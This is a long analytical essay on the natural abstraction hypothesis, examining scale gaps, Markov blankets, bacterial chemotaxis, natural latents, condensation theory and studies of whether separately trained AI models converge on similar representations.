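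This test excludes many contrived partitions. For example, knowing only whether the number of molecules in the left half of a box is prime is much less useful for predicting whether it will be prime later than knowing the number itself, so this property lacks informational closure. Of the 15 ways to partition the fly's four states, only five are exactly closed: the full description, the single group that contains everything, the rooms, the halves, and an odd pairing of opposite corners, which groups the left half of each room with the right half of the other. The odd pairing passes because the fly has a fixed probability of moving to the other pair, whichever corner of its current pair it is in.

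A level can therefore be self-contained without lasting. The halves and the corner pairs are as self-contained as the rooms, but knowledge of either is useless within half a minute. Persistence alone isn't enough either, since the single group that contains everything lasts forever but gives no information. Of the 15 partitions, only the rooms are self-contained, long-lasting and informative without any of the short-lived detail. Requiring a level to be both self-contained and long-lasting gives the realist a much better test than either requirement alone.

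### Which systems have gaps

A gas in a box has one of the widest gaps between scales. The distance a molecule travels between collisions is less than a millionth of the width of a ten-centimeter box. The same few numbers are the right summary of the gas on any timescale between the nanoseconds in which collisions scramble the molecules and the hours in which a well-insulated box loses its heat.

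Computers have gaps because engineers put them there. As Erik and colleagues note, one can usually ignore the electrons in a chip and track only voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and track only logic. Designers keep the voltages for 0 and 1 well apart so that small disturbances don't change the result. Jansma and Hoel show that they can design a system in which only one scale above the most detailed one contributes. Living things also keep some features stable for far longer than the parts that carry them. A cat's cells replace most of their molecules many times while its DNA sequence stays almost the same.

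Critical magnets and turbulent fluids lack such gaps over wide ranges. Some of the networks that Jansma and Hoel study also lack them, with causal contributions spread evenly across scales. Brains are harder to classify. The Santa Fe Institute's *Study* (2023) describes work by Kelle Dhein and Julia Bursten on how insects navigate. Researchers mostly agree about the neurons and the flight paths, but for decades they have disagreed about what happens in between. Some think insects build a map of their surroundings, and others think they combine separate instructions for separate tasks. This may only reflect a lack of evidence, but it suggests that a system can have clear levels at both ends without having a clear one in the middle.

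A mug's physical structure separates some scales but not others. A summary for any hand, paw or camera can leave out the jiggling of atoms in the glaze. But a hand on the handle touches features of many sizes between a single atom and the whole mug, including scratches, droplets, bumps in the glaze and the curve of the handle. The broken surface inside a crack typically has bumps of a wide range of sizes. Physics gives a clear reason to leave out the atoms, but much less reason to stop at bumps of a tenth of a millimeter instead of a twentieth. At the handle, that limit depends largely on the skin touching it.

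## Whether an agent's own boundary carries what its actions need

When physics allows several scales, a defender of the nesting reply can use the agent's body to choose among them. The summary that matters to an agent is then the information that crosses its skin or membrane. This works only if the body has a definite edge and enough information crosses it for the agent to act well.

### A bacterium following sugar

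In the AXRP interview, Wentworth explains how *E. coli* in a tray soon gather around a sugar cube dropped among them. A cell keeps swimming while the sugar concentration rises. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles in place and sets off in a random direction. He says a cell this small gets extremely noisy measurements, so it has to track the concentration over time.

The physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out in 1977 how noisy such measurements must be. Treat the cell as a sphere of radius a, in water that contains c sugar molecules per unit of volume, and let D be the rate at which the molecules diffuse. A cell that caught every molecule that touched it would catch

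4πDac

molecules per second. For a radius of one micrometer and glucose at ten nanomolar (about six molecules per cubic micrometer), that is roughly 53,000. The cell needs surprisingly few receptors to catch many of these molecules. About 3,100 receptors, each one nanometer in radius, would catch half of them while covering less than a thousandth of the surface, because a molecule that misses a receptor usually bumps into the cell many more times before it wanders off.

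The cell therefore catches about 26,000 molecules per second, with a random error of about 0.6 percent. Suppose the concentration rises by 1 percent every ten micrometers and the cell swims at 20 micrometers per second. Each second of swimming up the gradient raises the concentration around the cell by 2 percent. The error in comparing one second with the next is about 0.9 percent, so the cell can usually tell whether the concentration is rising or falling. Comparing the concentrations at its front and back would work much worse, because they differ by only 0.2 percent and the error would be about 1.2 percent.

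Averaging for longer reduces the error, but physics limits how long the cell can usefully average, whatever its goals. Collisions with water molecules turn it by about 30 degrees in a second, and after about ten seconds it faces a direction unrelated to its original one. Older measurements then no longer show whether its current direction is a good one.

The receptors' total doesn't record which molecule arrived, where it landed or what path it took. A glucose molecule wanders about two micrometers, the length of the cell, in one millisecond, so its exact position soon stops mattering. The cell doesn't keep the total for long. Wentworth describes a sensor that carries more phosphate groups while the sugar concentration is rising and returns to its usual number when the concentration levels off. In real cells, methyl groups on the receptors provide most of this memory, and phosphate groups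 carry the fast signal to the motors. Either way, the motors receive little more than whether the concentration has been rising or falling.

This is enough because diffusion smooths the sugar into a gradient that points the same way over many cell lengths. If runs toward the sugar last 1.2 seconds and runs away from it last 1.0, a cell moving along a line gains about 1.8 micrometers per second and covers a millimeter in about nine minutes.

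More information would still help. A snapshot of every sugar molecule within 20 micrometers, about 200,000 of them, would immediately show the direction of the gradient. But the cell could use the snapshot only to estimate the gradient. The nesting reply works well at this boundary because physics reduces the molecular detail to a short summary that is good enough to act on.

### Markov blankets from cells to organisms

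Wentworth says in the interview that no physically fundamental barrier separates an agent from its environment, although the cell's membrane looks like an obvious place to draw the boundary. He regards the agent as an abstraction and its boundary as part of that abstraction. The nesting reply could then become circular, because we would need a summary to find the boundary and a boundary to find the summary.

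One option is to look for boundaries in how variables depend on one another. In a network of causes and effects, the Markov blanket of a variable is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes it independent of all the rest. It contains the variable's direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with seven variables. Variables 2 and 3 cause variable 5, which causes 6 and 7, and variable 4 shares an effect with 5. Once we know these five variables, variable 1 gives no further information about variable 5.

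Wentworth defines "far away" with a series of nested Markov blankets, which can have any shape. But a blanket isn't necessarily a short summary. The bacterium's blanket might include the state of every receptor and every patch of membrane, while its motors respond to a single trend.

Kirchhoff and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For a bacterium, these are roughly its receptors and the motors that turn its flagella. The division comes from the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that organisms survive by keeping their sensory states unsurprising. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) argued that blankets arise wherever forces act only over short distances. Wentworth's argument from locality starts from the same condition.

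According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, these blankets nest. The blankets of organelles lie inside those of cells, which lie inside those of organs and whole organisms, and some blankets extend into the environment. The larger ones change more slowly and constrain the faster activity inside them. This would give the nesting reply a series of boundaries that living things maintain themselves, so nobody else has to draw them.

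Markov blankets are very common. This helps show that boundaries exist, but it also means that having a blanket can't pick out which boundary belongs to the agent. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe two pendulum clocks hanging from a beam that can move. Once we know how the beam moves, neither pendulum's motion gives any further information about the other's, so the beam is a Markov blanket. To avoid treating clocks as autonomous agents, Kirchhoff and colleagues also require that an autonomous system be able to choose between actions by their expected consequences. *On Bayesian mechanics*, a 2023 defense of the free energy principle, argues that essentially all physical systems have blankets. It cites a result that, for a broad class of randomly varying systems, the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as the system grows.

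Some supporters accept this. Allen and Friston (2018), in *From cognitivism to autopoiesis*, call the placing of a blanket "essentially relative and variable" and describe a near-infinite regress of blankets within blankets. A cell can also stop acting as part of the larger agent while remaining inside the body. Bennett (2024), in *Meat Meets Machine! Multiscale Competency Enables Causal Learning*, gives the example of cancer, in which cells that lose their informational connection to the rest of the body pursue goals of their own.

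### Blankets in the organism or in the model

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that supporters of the free energy principle confuse two kinds of Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket", named after Judea Pearl, who introduced Markov blankets in 1988, is a set of variables in someone's model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. The paper compares the first to a contour line on a map and the second to a mountain.

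They trace the confusion to a simulation in Friston's 2013 paper, in which particles moving through a fluid form a blob. Friston picked out the eight most densely connected particles as "internal" and calculated their blanket, which surrounds them much as a membrane surrounds a cell. But the result depends on his choices. He could have picked more or fewer particles, and he counted only electrochemical influences, although the particles also exert Newtonian forces on each other. A different threshold for what counts as an influence would also have produced a different network.

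Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows that even a correct blanket can be in the wrong place. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each make the same spinal neurons fire. Suppose each happens 10 percent of the time, independently, and the neurons fire whenever either does. If we know only that the neurons fired, the probability of a command is 53 percent. If we then learn that the hammer struck, it drops back to 10 percent. The hammer gives information about the command that the neurons don't, so it belongs to the command's Markov blanket, though few people would call it part of the patient's boundary.

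A more detailed model can replace the hammer in the blanket with the tendon by including the tendon's stretching as a step between the hammer and the neurons. But another step could then be added between the tendon and the neurons, and so on down to the chemicals at the last synapse. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the location of a blanket depends partly on modeling choices.

In the bacterium, too, the memory's blanket depends on which variables the model includes, even when the bacterium itself is the same. A receptor's activity depends on the sugar outside the cell and on the methyl groups that store the cell's memory. If a model connects the sugar directly to the receptor's activity, the outside sugar belongs to the memory's blanket. If the model also includes whether sugar has bound to the receptor, binding takes the outside sugar's place in the blanket.

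Bruineberg and colleagues' article drew 35 published commentaries. Several defenders of the free energy principle, including Friston and Maxwell Ramstead, replied that there is only one kind of Markov blanket, which people use for different purposes. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) saw a continuum between blankets as tools and blankets as parts of the world. Spector and Graham (2022) objected that the principle doesn't specify which large-scale or small-scale variables to use.

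In their response, *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) maintained that the two kinds of Markov blanket are different. Friston himself had written that the present state of a process separates its past from its future, as a Markov blanket does, but isn't the sort of blanket his theory uses. His theory needs further assumptions about which parts of a system influence which. This is a strong reply, because anyone who draws conclusions about real organisms from Friston blankets has to defend those assumptions too.

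In *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing*, Btesh, Bramley and Lagnado (2022) argue that agents have to represent their own boundaries to work out what their actions cause, which puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder." The bacterium shows what can go wrong without such a representation. A rise in concentration produces the same signal whether the cell has moved or the water has changed. So if an experimenter suddenly adds sugar evenly to the water, the cells swim on without tumbling for a while, although no direction is better than any other.

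The criticism weakens the idea that mathematics alone can find an agent's edge, but the nesting reply doesn't need an exact edge. Information about the sugar has to cross every closed surface between the sugar and the bacterium's motors, so the motors can't receive more than each surface lets through. It therefore makes little difference whether we draw the boundary at the receptors or in the water just outside them. The membrane is also a lasting physical structure, however we model it.

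The choice matters more for agents that extend themselves with other objects. Kirchhoff and colleagues use the example of a spider that detects flies through vibrations in its web. If we count the web as part of the spider, the summary at its boundary describes where and how hard the fly struck. If we don't, it describes how the threads move at the spider's feet. The physics is the same either way, but it determines a summary only after someone decides what belongs to the spider.

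### A key and its lock

The exact cuts on a door key matter for opening one lock and for almost nothing else nearby. Suppose a key has five cuts, each with ten possible depths. That allows 100,000 patterns, so specifying one takes about 16.6 bits. The key opens the door only if every cut lifts its pin to the right height. Someone hanging the key on a hook, weighing it or sweeping it off a table can ignore the pattern.

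Even so, contact with the lock produces a very short summary of the key. The key contains about 10²³ atoms, but five digits are enough to predict whether it will turn. Scratches, color and errors of a few hundredths of a millimeter usually make no difference. This supports the nesting reply, because the lock's mechanism determines which details matter.

The cuts also come close to being a natural latent between the key and its lock, which may even be miles apart. A locksmith can read the pattern from either one, and once he knows it, the scratches on the key give him no information about the dirt in the lock. But the latent covers only the key, the lock and any copies, and a city contains a huge number of similar latents. The theory correctly counts the pattern as natural but gives no one a reason to notice this one in particular.

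A locked-out tenant and a scrap dealer can hold the same key in equally sensitive hands. The tenant needs to know the shape of its cuts, while the dealer needs to know its weight and alloy. Both can feel the teeth and the weight, so the difference in what they need to know comes entirely from their goals, not from their boundaries or senses.

A tiny flaw hidden inside the metal is a different problem. Neither of them can feel it, but it may make the key snap in the lock. People can't use information that hasn't reached them, whatever their goal. They would have to test the key by bending or X-raying it, or carry a spare.

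Close-range detail can therefore cause trouble for two reasons, with different consequences for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The first is that a detail may not cross the boundary, so everyone with the same senses lacks it. They may all fail at the task, but their summaries will still agree. Better instruments solve this problem but not the second, in which a detail crosses the boundary but matters only because of a goal. Each person may then succeed while using a different part of the same summary.

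Whether a summary includes the key's cuts also depends on where we draw the neighborhood. The key and a randomly chosen lock behave like the two coins under cups. The cuts and the pins together determine whether the door will open, but the cuts alone give no information about it. If we put the lock inside the key's neighborhood and keep only what the key alone implies about the door, we will discard the cuts, which the tenant needs.

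Even the bacterium depends on something like a lock, because it can feed only on molecules with the right shape. The mirror-image form of glucose has the same weight as ordinary glucose and diffuses just as fast, but the proteins that carry glucose into the cell hardly take it up. Concentration is a good guide to where the molecules are, but not to whether the cell can feed on them.

### A mouse and one particular cat

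Tailcalled's example of a mouse that has to avoid the cat on every encounter, not just the fifth, raises a problem that doesn't depend on touch. Wentworth's rule about size favors, by default, the features all cats share, but the mouse's survival may depend on facts about this particular cat.

The example supports Wentworth in one respect. On the first encounter, the mouse can't know anything about this cat in particular, so it has to rely on something cats share, such as their smell. Laboratory mice that have never met a cat avoid that smell. A mouse that had to learn about each cat separately might be killed before it learned to avoid the first one.

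But knowing what cats have in common isn't enough to save a mouse. It also has to know where this particular cat is, which way it is facing and whether it is asleep. Most of this information travels easily across a room by sight, sound or smell. The argument from locality explains well why the mouse can get it, but not why the cat's position matters so much more than a chair's, which the mouse can perceive just as easily.

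The mouse's goals also affect how finely it should distinguish sounds. Suppose fleeing means losing one unit of food and being caught is as bad as losing 1,000. The mouse should flee whenever the probability of a cat is above one in 1,000. It should run from a rustle that has a one in 200 chance of being a cat, but not from one that has a one in 2,000 chance. A person in the same kitchen who only wants to know whether to open the door for the cat can ignore both sounds.

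If the mouse and the person have the same information, they should agree about both probabilities. The exact summary of the sound keeps these probabilities, and each listener's way of dividing the sounds is a function of that summary. This fits conditional observer-independence. But if the mouse has room for only a rough summary, it should keep the distinction between one in 200 and one in 2,000, which the person can drop.

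Wentworth has a partial answer to worries about goals. He told Filan that people care about trees, windows and their own trousers much more than about fluctuations in quantum fields. If most goals concern large-scale things, the summaries a goal requires are usually among those physics already provides. This is plausible for the mouse, which wants to avoid a cat rather than a certain arrangement of atoms. It narrows the choice of summaries a great deal, but the kitchen still contains many large-scale things to choose from, including the cat and the chair.

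### Guessing the detail before contact

An agent often has to act before it can examine what it is about to touch. Someone reaching for a mug across a table can see its position and shape but has to prepare for a surface she can't yet feel. She needs some idea of which surface details are plausible, given what she can see.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth acknowledges that his theory doesn't yet explain how to efficiently sample a system's low-level state given its high-level summary, which means generating detailed states with the right probabilities. Natural latents summarize the information that matters over long distances, he writes, but even after accounting for that information, "we still don't know how to sample a small low-level neighborhood."

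The obstacle is the neighborhood's own boundary. To generate a plausible patch of glaze, we first need a plausible state for the glaze around it, and Wentworth says he doesn't know how to generate that either. Starting with a larger patch leaves the same problem, because that patch also has a boundary.

A row of magnetic atoms shows why the boundary matters. Suppose each atom points up or down, and neighbors point the same way 90 percent of the time. If the atoms on both sides of a gap point up, the one between them points up 98.8 percent of the time. If they point in opposite directions, it points up half the time. Now suppose we set the two outer atoms by tossing coins and fill the gap using these probabilities. The middle atom will agree with its left neighbor only about 74 percent of the time instead of 90. The rule for filling the gap was right, but the result is wrong because real atoms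 two places apart agree 82 percent of the time and our coins agreed only half the time.

A row is easy to fix because we can generate its atoms in order from left to right. Surfaces and solids are harder because each patch has neighbors on many sides. A common method starts with any state and repeatedly regenerates small patches to fit their surroundings. Given enough time, this usually produces typical states, but for some systems it takes impractically long.

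This gap matters for the nesting reply because the nesting proof works only outward, from the handle to the wall, and gives no method for going back, even to a range of likely possibilities. The bacterium avoids the problem by measuring the sugar as it swims, and a wrong turn delays it by only a second or so. A person can likewise touch a mug gently before lifting it. Exploration is much less useful when the first contact is dangerous, as it is for the mouse.

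Physics fixes some short summaries at close range, such as the sugar gradient and the five cuts on the key, and anyone who wants to reach the sugar or open the door has good reason to use them. The close-range objection was therefore too strong when it originally claimed that the argument from locality gives no reason to expect agreement about the facts agents need for action. A narrower objection survives. Before contact, an agent may lack details that its action depends on, and there is no known general method for efficiently generating realistic possibilities from the distant summary. After contact, the agent usually receives far more information than it can use, and physics doesn't determine which part its goals require.

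## Whether agents working at different scales can share concepts

Suppose one agent keeps the summary of a mug at the handle and another keeps the summary at the far wall. Because the summaries nest, the agent at the handle can work out the other's summary from its own, but the agent at the wall cannot do the same. Suppose also that the handle summary has eight equally likely values and the wall summary has two, each covering four of the eight. A report from the agent at the handle then contains three bits, only one of which the agent at the wall can interpret. A report from the agent at the wall gives the agent at the handle that one bit and leaves four possibilities open. The agent at the handle has to convert between the summaries, because the other agent has no concepts for the distinctions that the conversion drops.

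This holds only if the finer summary covers the whole system. An ant on one square millimeter of glaze knows that patch better than any person does, but it can't work out where the mug is, or even that there is a mug. You can't tell from a complete description of one person's cells how many people in the town have the flu. An agent at a finer scale often knows more detail about a smaller part of the system, and then neither agent can translate for the other until someone collects reports from many parts.

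Sharing a concept requires less than sharing information, since a person at the wall can know what a crack is without knowing whether this mug has one. It is harder to say when two agents who developed their concepts separately must have concepts that can be translated into each other.

### What the translation theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about two agents, Alice and Bob, who explain what they observe with latent variables, which they infer instead of observing directly. It assumes that

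- Alice and Bob assign the same joint probabilities to two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else;
- they agree on what belongs to X₁ and what belongs to X₂;
- each agent's latent satisfies mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known.

Alice's latent is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. Alice can be certain that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if Λ_A also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own.

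Redundancy is enough for the same reason that one cat's genome determines the features it shares with all cats. If Λ_B left Bob unsure about Λ_A, he could still learn something new about X₂ from X₁, which mediation rules out. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. Mediation would then hold trivially, since learning X₁ again would give him no new information about X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

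The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's, and Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks. Each latent determines the other only if both are natural.

The theorem also applies when there are small errors. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from zero to one and toss it in two batches of a thousand. The side that wins the first batch nearly always wins the second too, so someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first winner. The theorem implies that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that winner. The bound gets looser as the number of parts grows, so they recommend treating a thousand rolls of a die as two batches of five hundred.

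The assumption that agents divide the world in the same way matters most when they work at different scales. Suppose a house has two floors, each with an east room and a west room. Each floor has its own heating, which is on or off, and each side has its own electrical circuit, which is live or dead. An independent coin toss determines each of these four states, and anyone in a room can tell whether it has heat and power.

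Alice divides the house into east and west. Each side has a room on both floors, so each reveals both heating settings, and the two sides have nothing else in common. Her natural latent is the pair of heating settings. Bob divides the house into upstairs and downstairs, and by the same reasoning his natural latent is the state of the two circuits. They agree on the probability of everything observable in the four rooms, and each has an exact natural latent, but hers gives no information about his. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Bob's latent fails the mediation condition for Alice's division. Knowing the circuits doesn't make east and west independent.

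Agents at different scales usually divide the world into different parts. A person divides a kitchen into mugs, plates and chairs, while an ant divides a mug into patches. Their concepts still translate in one direction when an agent can work out the broader latent from small parts, as it can work out most of what a tree's species has in common from a few of the tree's cells. But in Wentworth's example of the repeatedly copied string, someone who studies a single string can't recover the average length of a generation, even though it is a lasting fact.

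### Attaching concepts to sets of observations

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation can describe Alice's and Bob's divisions together. It starts from "given variables", such as what one can observe in each room, and attaches each latent variable to the set of given variables it helps to explain. The upstairs heating is attached to the two upstairs rooms, the east circuit to the two east rooms, and so on. Anyone who describes all four rooms this way has both Alice's concepts and Bob's.

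Abram Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation*, compares it to running an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Material that bears on two questions should go in one notebook with both tags, because a clerk answering both would have to fetch separate copies. Tagging a notebook too widely makes clerks fetch it when they don't need it.

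In symbols, let Y_A be the latent attached to a set A of givens. The cost of asking about a set Q is

cost(Q) = Σ H(Y_A | latents attached to larger sets containing A),

where H is entropy in bits and the sum covers every A that overlaps Q. The cost can't be less than the entropy of the answers themselves. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every possible Q.

*Elementary condensation*, a 2026 essay by Kirchner, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A coin toss sets the topic of three words to animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. If we store the words separately, each takes two bits, so answering a question about two of them requires four bits. But two words together contain only three bits of information, because they share a topic. If we store the topic once, attached to all three words,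 and add one bit for each word, the question requires only three bits. If we attach the topic to only the last two words, the first needs its own copy, and a question about the first two requires four bits.

According to *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, a 2026 essay by Gillen and Chiang, a condensation is perfect only if each given in a set is enough on its own to determine the latent attached to that set. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same givens must agree: for any set, the latents that one condensation attaches to that set and to all larger sets containing it together determine the corresponding latents in the other condensation, and vice versa.

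The bundle is necessary because the separate latents may not match. Suppose two people record each word as "first" or "second" on a list for its topic. Both list "cat" before "dog", but one lists "hammer" before "saw" and the other does the opposite. Each can translate the other's "first" exactly, but only if they know the topic. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which one latent belongs to all the givens and everything else belongs to a single given.

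Some systems, such as the two coins under cups and the message about whether they match, have no perfect condensation. None of the three alone gives any information about another, so a latent that could be determined from either of two of them would have to be constant. We therefore have to store all three separately, which takes three bits, even though they contain only two bits in total because any two determine the third. Demski also points out that the theory ignores computation, so it doesn't penalize an answer that would take the clerk a century to work out.

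### Agreement without gaps between scales

Real data rarely allow a perfect condensation, but Eisenstat's more general theorem covers approximate ones. In *Research directions in condensation*, he informally describes how closely the latents in two descriptions should match. Two latents are well separated if the sets of observations they affect differ by a lot. If all the latents are well separated in both descriptions, they should match one to one. If this is true of only one description, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If it is true of neither, each latent is still a function of a few of the other description's latents.

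He illustrates the last case with a random walk, which has no gaps between scales. Suppose a walker goes one step up or down each second, depending on a coin toss. Two observers each record the height every 16 seconds, but the second starts eight seconds after the first, so they never record at the same time. The second observer can still estimate any of the first's records from their own records just before and after it, with a typical error of two steps. If the second observer had records from two seconds before and after, the typical error would be one step.

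This makes the lack of gaps less of a problem than it first appears. Two agents who average a surface over slightly different lengths won't have the same concepts, but each may be able to rebuild the other's from a few of their own, taken at a slightly finer scale. Eisenstat doesn't know whether this extends to a magnet at its critical temperature, where the theorem would have to relate two renormalization schemes that group the spins differently.

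Condensation still requires a choice, because somebody has to supply the list of givens. Demski suggests reading the givens as "questions of interest to us." He reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and wants to explain what agents have in common without assuming that one way of representing things is right for everyone. But Demski notes that once the givens are settled, the mathematics determines the right latents. This is very close to conditional observer-independence, except that the condition is a list of questions rather than a distance.

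Whether a method finds shared concepts can depend on the list of givens. Kirchner used word positions as the givens and scored several ways of extracting concepts from a language model. On the opening words of children's stories, the best method found a concept attached to all eight positions, roughly "once upon a time there was a". On random 12-word stretches of web text, no method beat storing the words separately by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner thinks givens based on grammatical phrases might still reveal shared concepts in ordinary text. He didn't test Eisenstat's main claim, that two descriptions with good scores will contain the same concepts.

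### Learning a concept when it is needed

Wentworth has a different reason to expect agents to understand each other. In his conversation with Soto, he argued that some goals reward general intelligence. Someone playing a game whose winning condition is announced only near the end should spend the early turns collecting resources, gathering information and building tools with many uses. Such an agent benefits from knowing many abstractions and being able to learn new ones quickly. Wentworth thinks people are like this. Nobody keeps track of every natural abstraction, but he claims people could learn basically any of them if they needed to. He expects that even if an AI had a goal about tiny molecular patterns, he could understand the relevant concept once he paid attention to it.

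Soto restated this in terms of senses. People can't see infrared light, but they can use what they do see to work out that it exists and build a thermal camera. They can then track temperature patterns almost as if they saw them. Two agents who have learned to extend their senses will keep doing so, because more information is sometimes useful. The differences between their original senses will matter less and less. Wentworth agreed. Soto found the expectation reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments for it, and he acknowledged that the order in which agents learn things might leave some lasting differences.

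One reader objected that an agent can learn a concept for its own purposes much more easily than it can learn one that another agent uses for an unknown purpose. A goal directs attention to the right observations, and without it there are too many places to look. The reader also thought the gas was a misleading example, because it has one good summary and no useful intermediate levels. An ordinary environment has a huge number of natural abstractions at many levels, and an agent with limited time and memory learns only the few that serve its goals.

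Condensation allows a separate latent for each set of observations, and twenty observations form more than a million sets. Even if an agent could learn each latent in a minute, checking them all would take about two years.

The same reader argued that a new concept may depend on many others. For example, to understand the bacterium's preference for ordinary glucose over its mirror image, someone needs the concepts of a molecule, of atoms bonded in fixed directions, and of a shape that doesn't match its own reflection. People ate sugar for thousands of years before anyone had these concepts, and paying closer attention to its taste would not have supplied them.

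This is a strong objection to the idea that people can pick up any concept on the fly, but a much weaker one to the idea that they can learn it eventually. Students now learn about mirror-image molecules in a few lessons because other people have already worked out the concepts it depends on and can teach them. A firefighter can use a thermal camera after a short demonstration without knowing how the detector works. Teaching and instruments make a new scale much easier to reach, provided someone has reached it before and is willing to help. An agent trying to understand a stranger's concepts at an unfamiliar scale may have no such help.

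Some concepts depend on a goal or custom more than on physics. Another reader doubted that anyone other than a religious Jew would naturally form the concept of a kosher animal, but thought an outsider who needed to predict people's behavior would learn it. That seems right. An agent can learn a concept it has no use for, but is unlikely to have learned it already.

### Whether AI models develop the same representations

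Researchers can use AI models to check how often separately trained systems arrive at similar concepts. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes represent the world more similarly as they improve. They gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each photograph and its caption, they compared which other items each model placed nearest. These lists of neighbors overlapped more when the models were more capable. Wentworth and Lorell cite this as part of their evidence that concepts converge in practice.

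Later tests complicated the result. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the similarity scores for the level that randomly paired inputs would produce. The overlap between neighbors still grew with model size, but similarity on a measure of overall geometry mostly did not, so they limited the claim to local neighborhoods. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that with a fixed number of neighbors, the overlap fell sharply on larger sets of test items, and they concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

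Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because they compare models at different scales. As researchers add test items but still count only each item's ten nearest neighbors, they compare the models on smaller and smaller differences between items.

A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose we have 1,000 mugs in ten shapes, with 100 of each. One model sorts them by shape and then by fine details of the glaze, while another sorts them only by shape and orders mugs of the same shape at random. The coarser representation is an exact function of the finer one, but the two models' lists of each mug's ten nearest neighbors overlap by only about 10 percent. Both models choose from the same 99 mugs, but one chooses by glaze and the other at random. With 10,000 mugs, still in ten shapes, the overlap falls to 1 percent. It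 returns to 10 percent if we compare 100 neighbors instead of ten.

Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. When the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the number of items, the overlap stayed nearly stable in several tests. They conclude that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale.

Shi and colleagues also question the finding that overall geometry doesn't converge. Gröger and colleagues took the best match over all pairs of layers in two models, and the best of many scores is high even by chance. For one family of language models, correcting for this changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85, but Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the network or at its end, the trend stayed positive. They therefore regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open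 question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some of the reported similarity may come from accidental correlations rather than a shared reality.

### Models of molecules and materials

Photographs and captions describe the world at a human scale, so they can't show what happens at other scales. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models that represent molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, some take proteins, and others take SMILES strings, which write a molecule as a line of text. The researchers gave the models structures from five datasets and compared the models' last hidden layers using four measures.

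Models that read strings and models that read atomic positions arranged small molecules in similar ways. They were less similar than models with the same kind of input, but more similar than vision and language models had previously been found to be. For proteins, models of sequence and models of folded structure matched nearly twice as well as the best pairs of string and atomic models did for small molecules. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately were more similar to the most accurate model. General language models given SMILES strings matched the atomic models about as well as specialized string models did.

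Training data mattered more than network design. Two models with very similar designs, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, ended up very different.

Similarity between models is evidence of a good shared concept only if the models also predict well, as the test on unfamiliar inputs shows. Most of the atomic models had trained on a large collection of materials. On structures from that collection, the accurate models agreed closely and the weaker ones each differed in their own way. On molecules very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. By measures of overall geometry, they agreed more about these molecules than about the familiar materials. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) tests the hypothesis on astronomical data, where physics provides an external reference to compare the models with.

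### The human-scale explanation

The critic who argued in 2026 that coarse-graining requires arbitrary choices thinks models converge because people mostly photograph and write about things that are close to their own size and matter to them, and because neural networks tend toward simple, smooth solutions. Models trained on such data would resemble each other even if nothing about reality favored their concepts over others. The critic expects models trained on quantum simulations or the large-scale structure of the universe to converge on different concepts, which may not translate into ours. The critic thinks combining all these datasets wouldn't solve the problem, because people would still have built the instruments and decided what to measure.

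This explanation accounts well for the results on photographs and captions, and it fits the finding that training data matters more than design. But the protein results are evidence against the part that relies on human culture. Although people chose which proteins to study, their habits and interests didn't create the relation between a protein's sequence and the shape it folds into. If models of sequence and models of structure arrange proteins similarly, that relation explains the similarity much better than a shared human point of view does.

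The objection's point about scale is harder to dismiss, and a defender of conditional observer-independence can accept most of it. If physics fixes a summary at each scale, models trained at the same scale should converge, and models trained at different scales should learn different concepts. But the critic thinks concepts from different scales may not translate into each other at all, while the nesting reply implies that the finer ones determine the coarser ones.

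The comparisons by Edamadaka and colleagues don't show which of these views is right, because both models in a pair represent the same molecules at the same scale. The language models are a partial exception, since they learned mostly from text that people wrote for each other. But that text includes a lot of chemistry, and chemists designed the SMILES notation to record which atoms are bonded.

A direct test would use photographs and atomic structures of the same samples. If the summaries are nested, the atomic representation should predict the photographic one better than the reverse. Counting shared neighbors can't detect this difference because it gives the same score in both directions. Information imbalance, one of the metrics Edamadaka and colleagues used, would suit this test because it measures separately how well each representation predicts the other.

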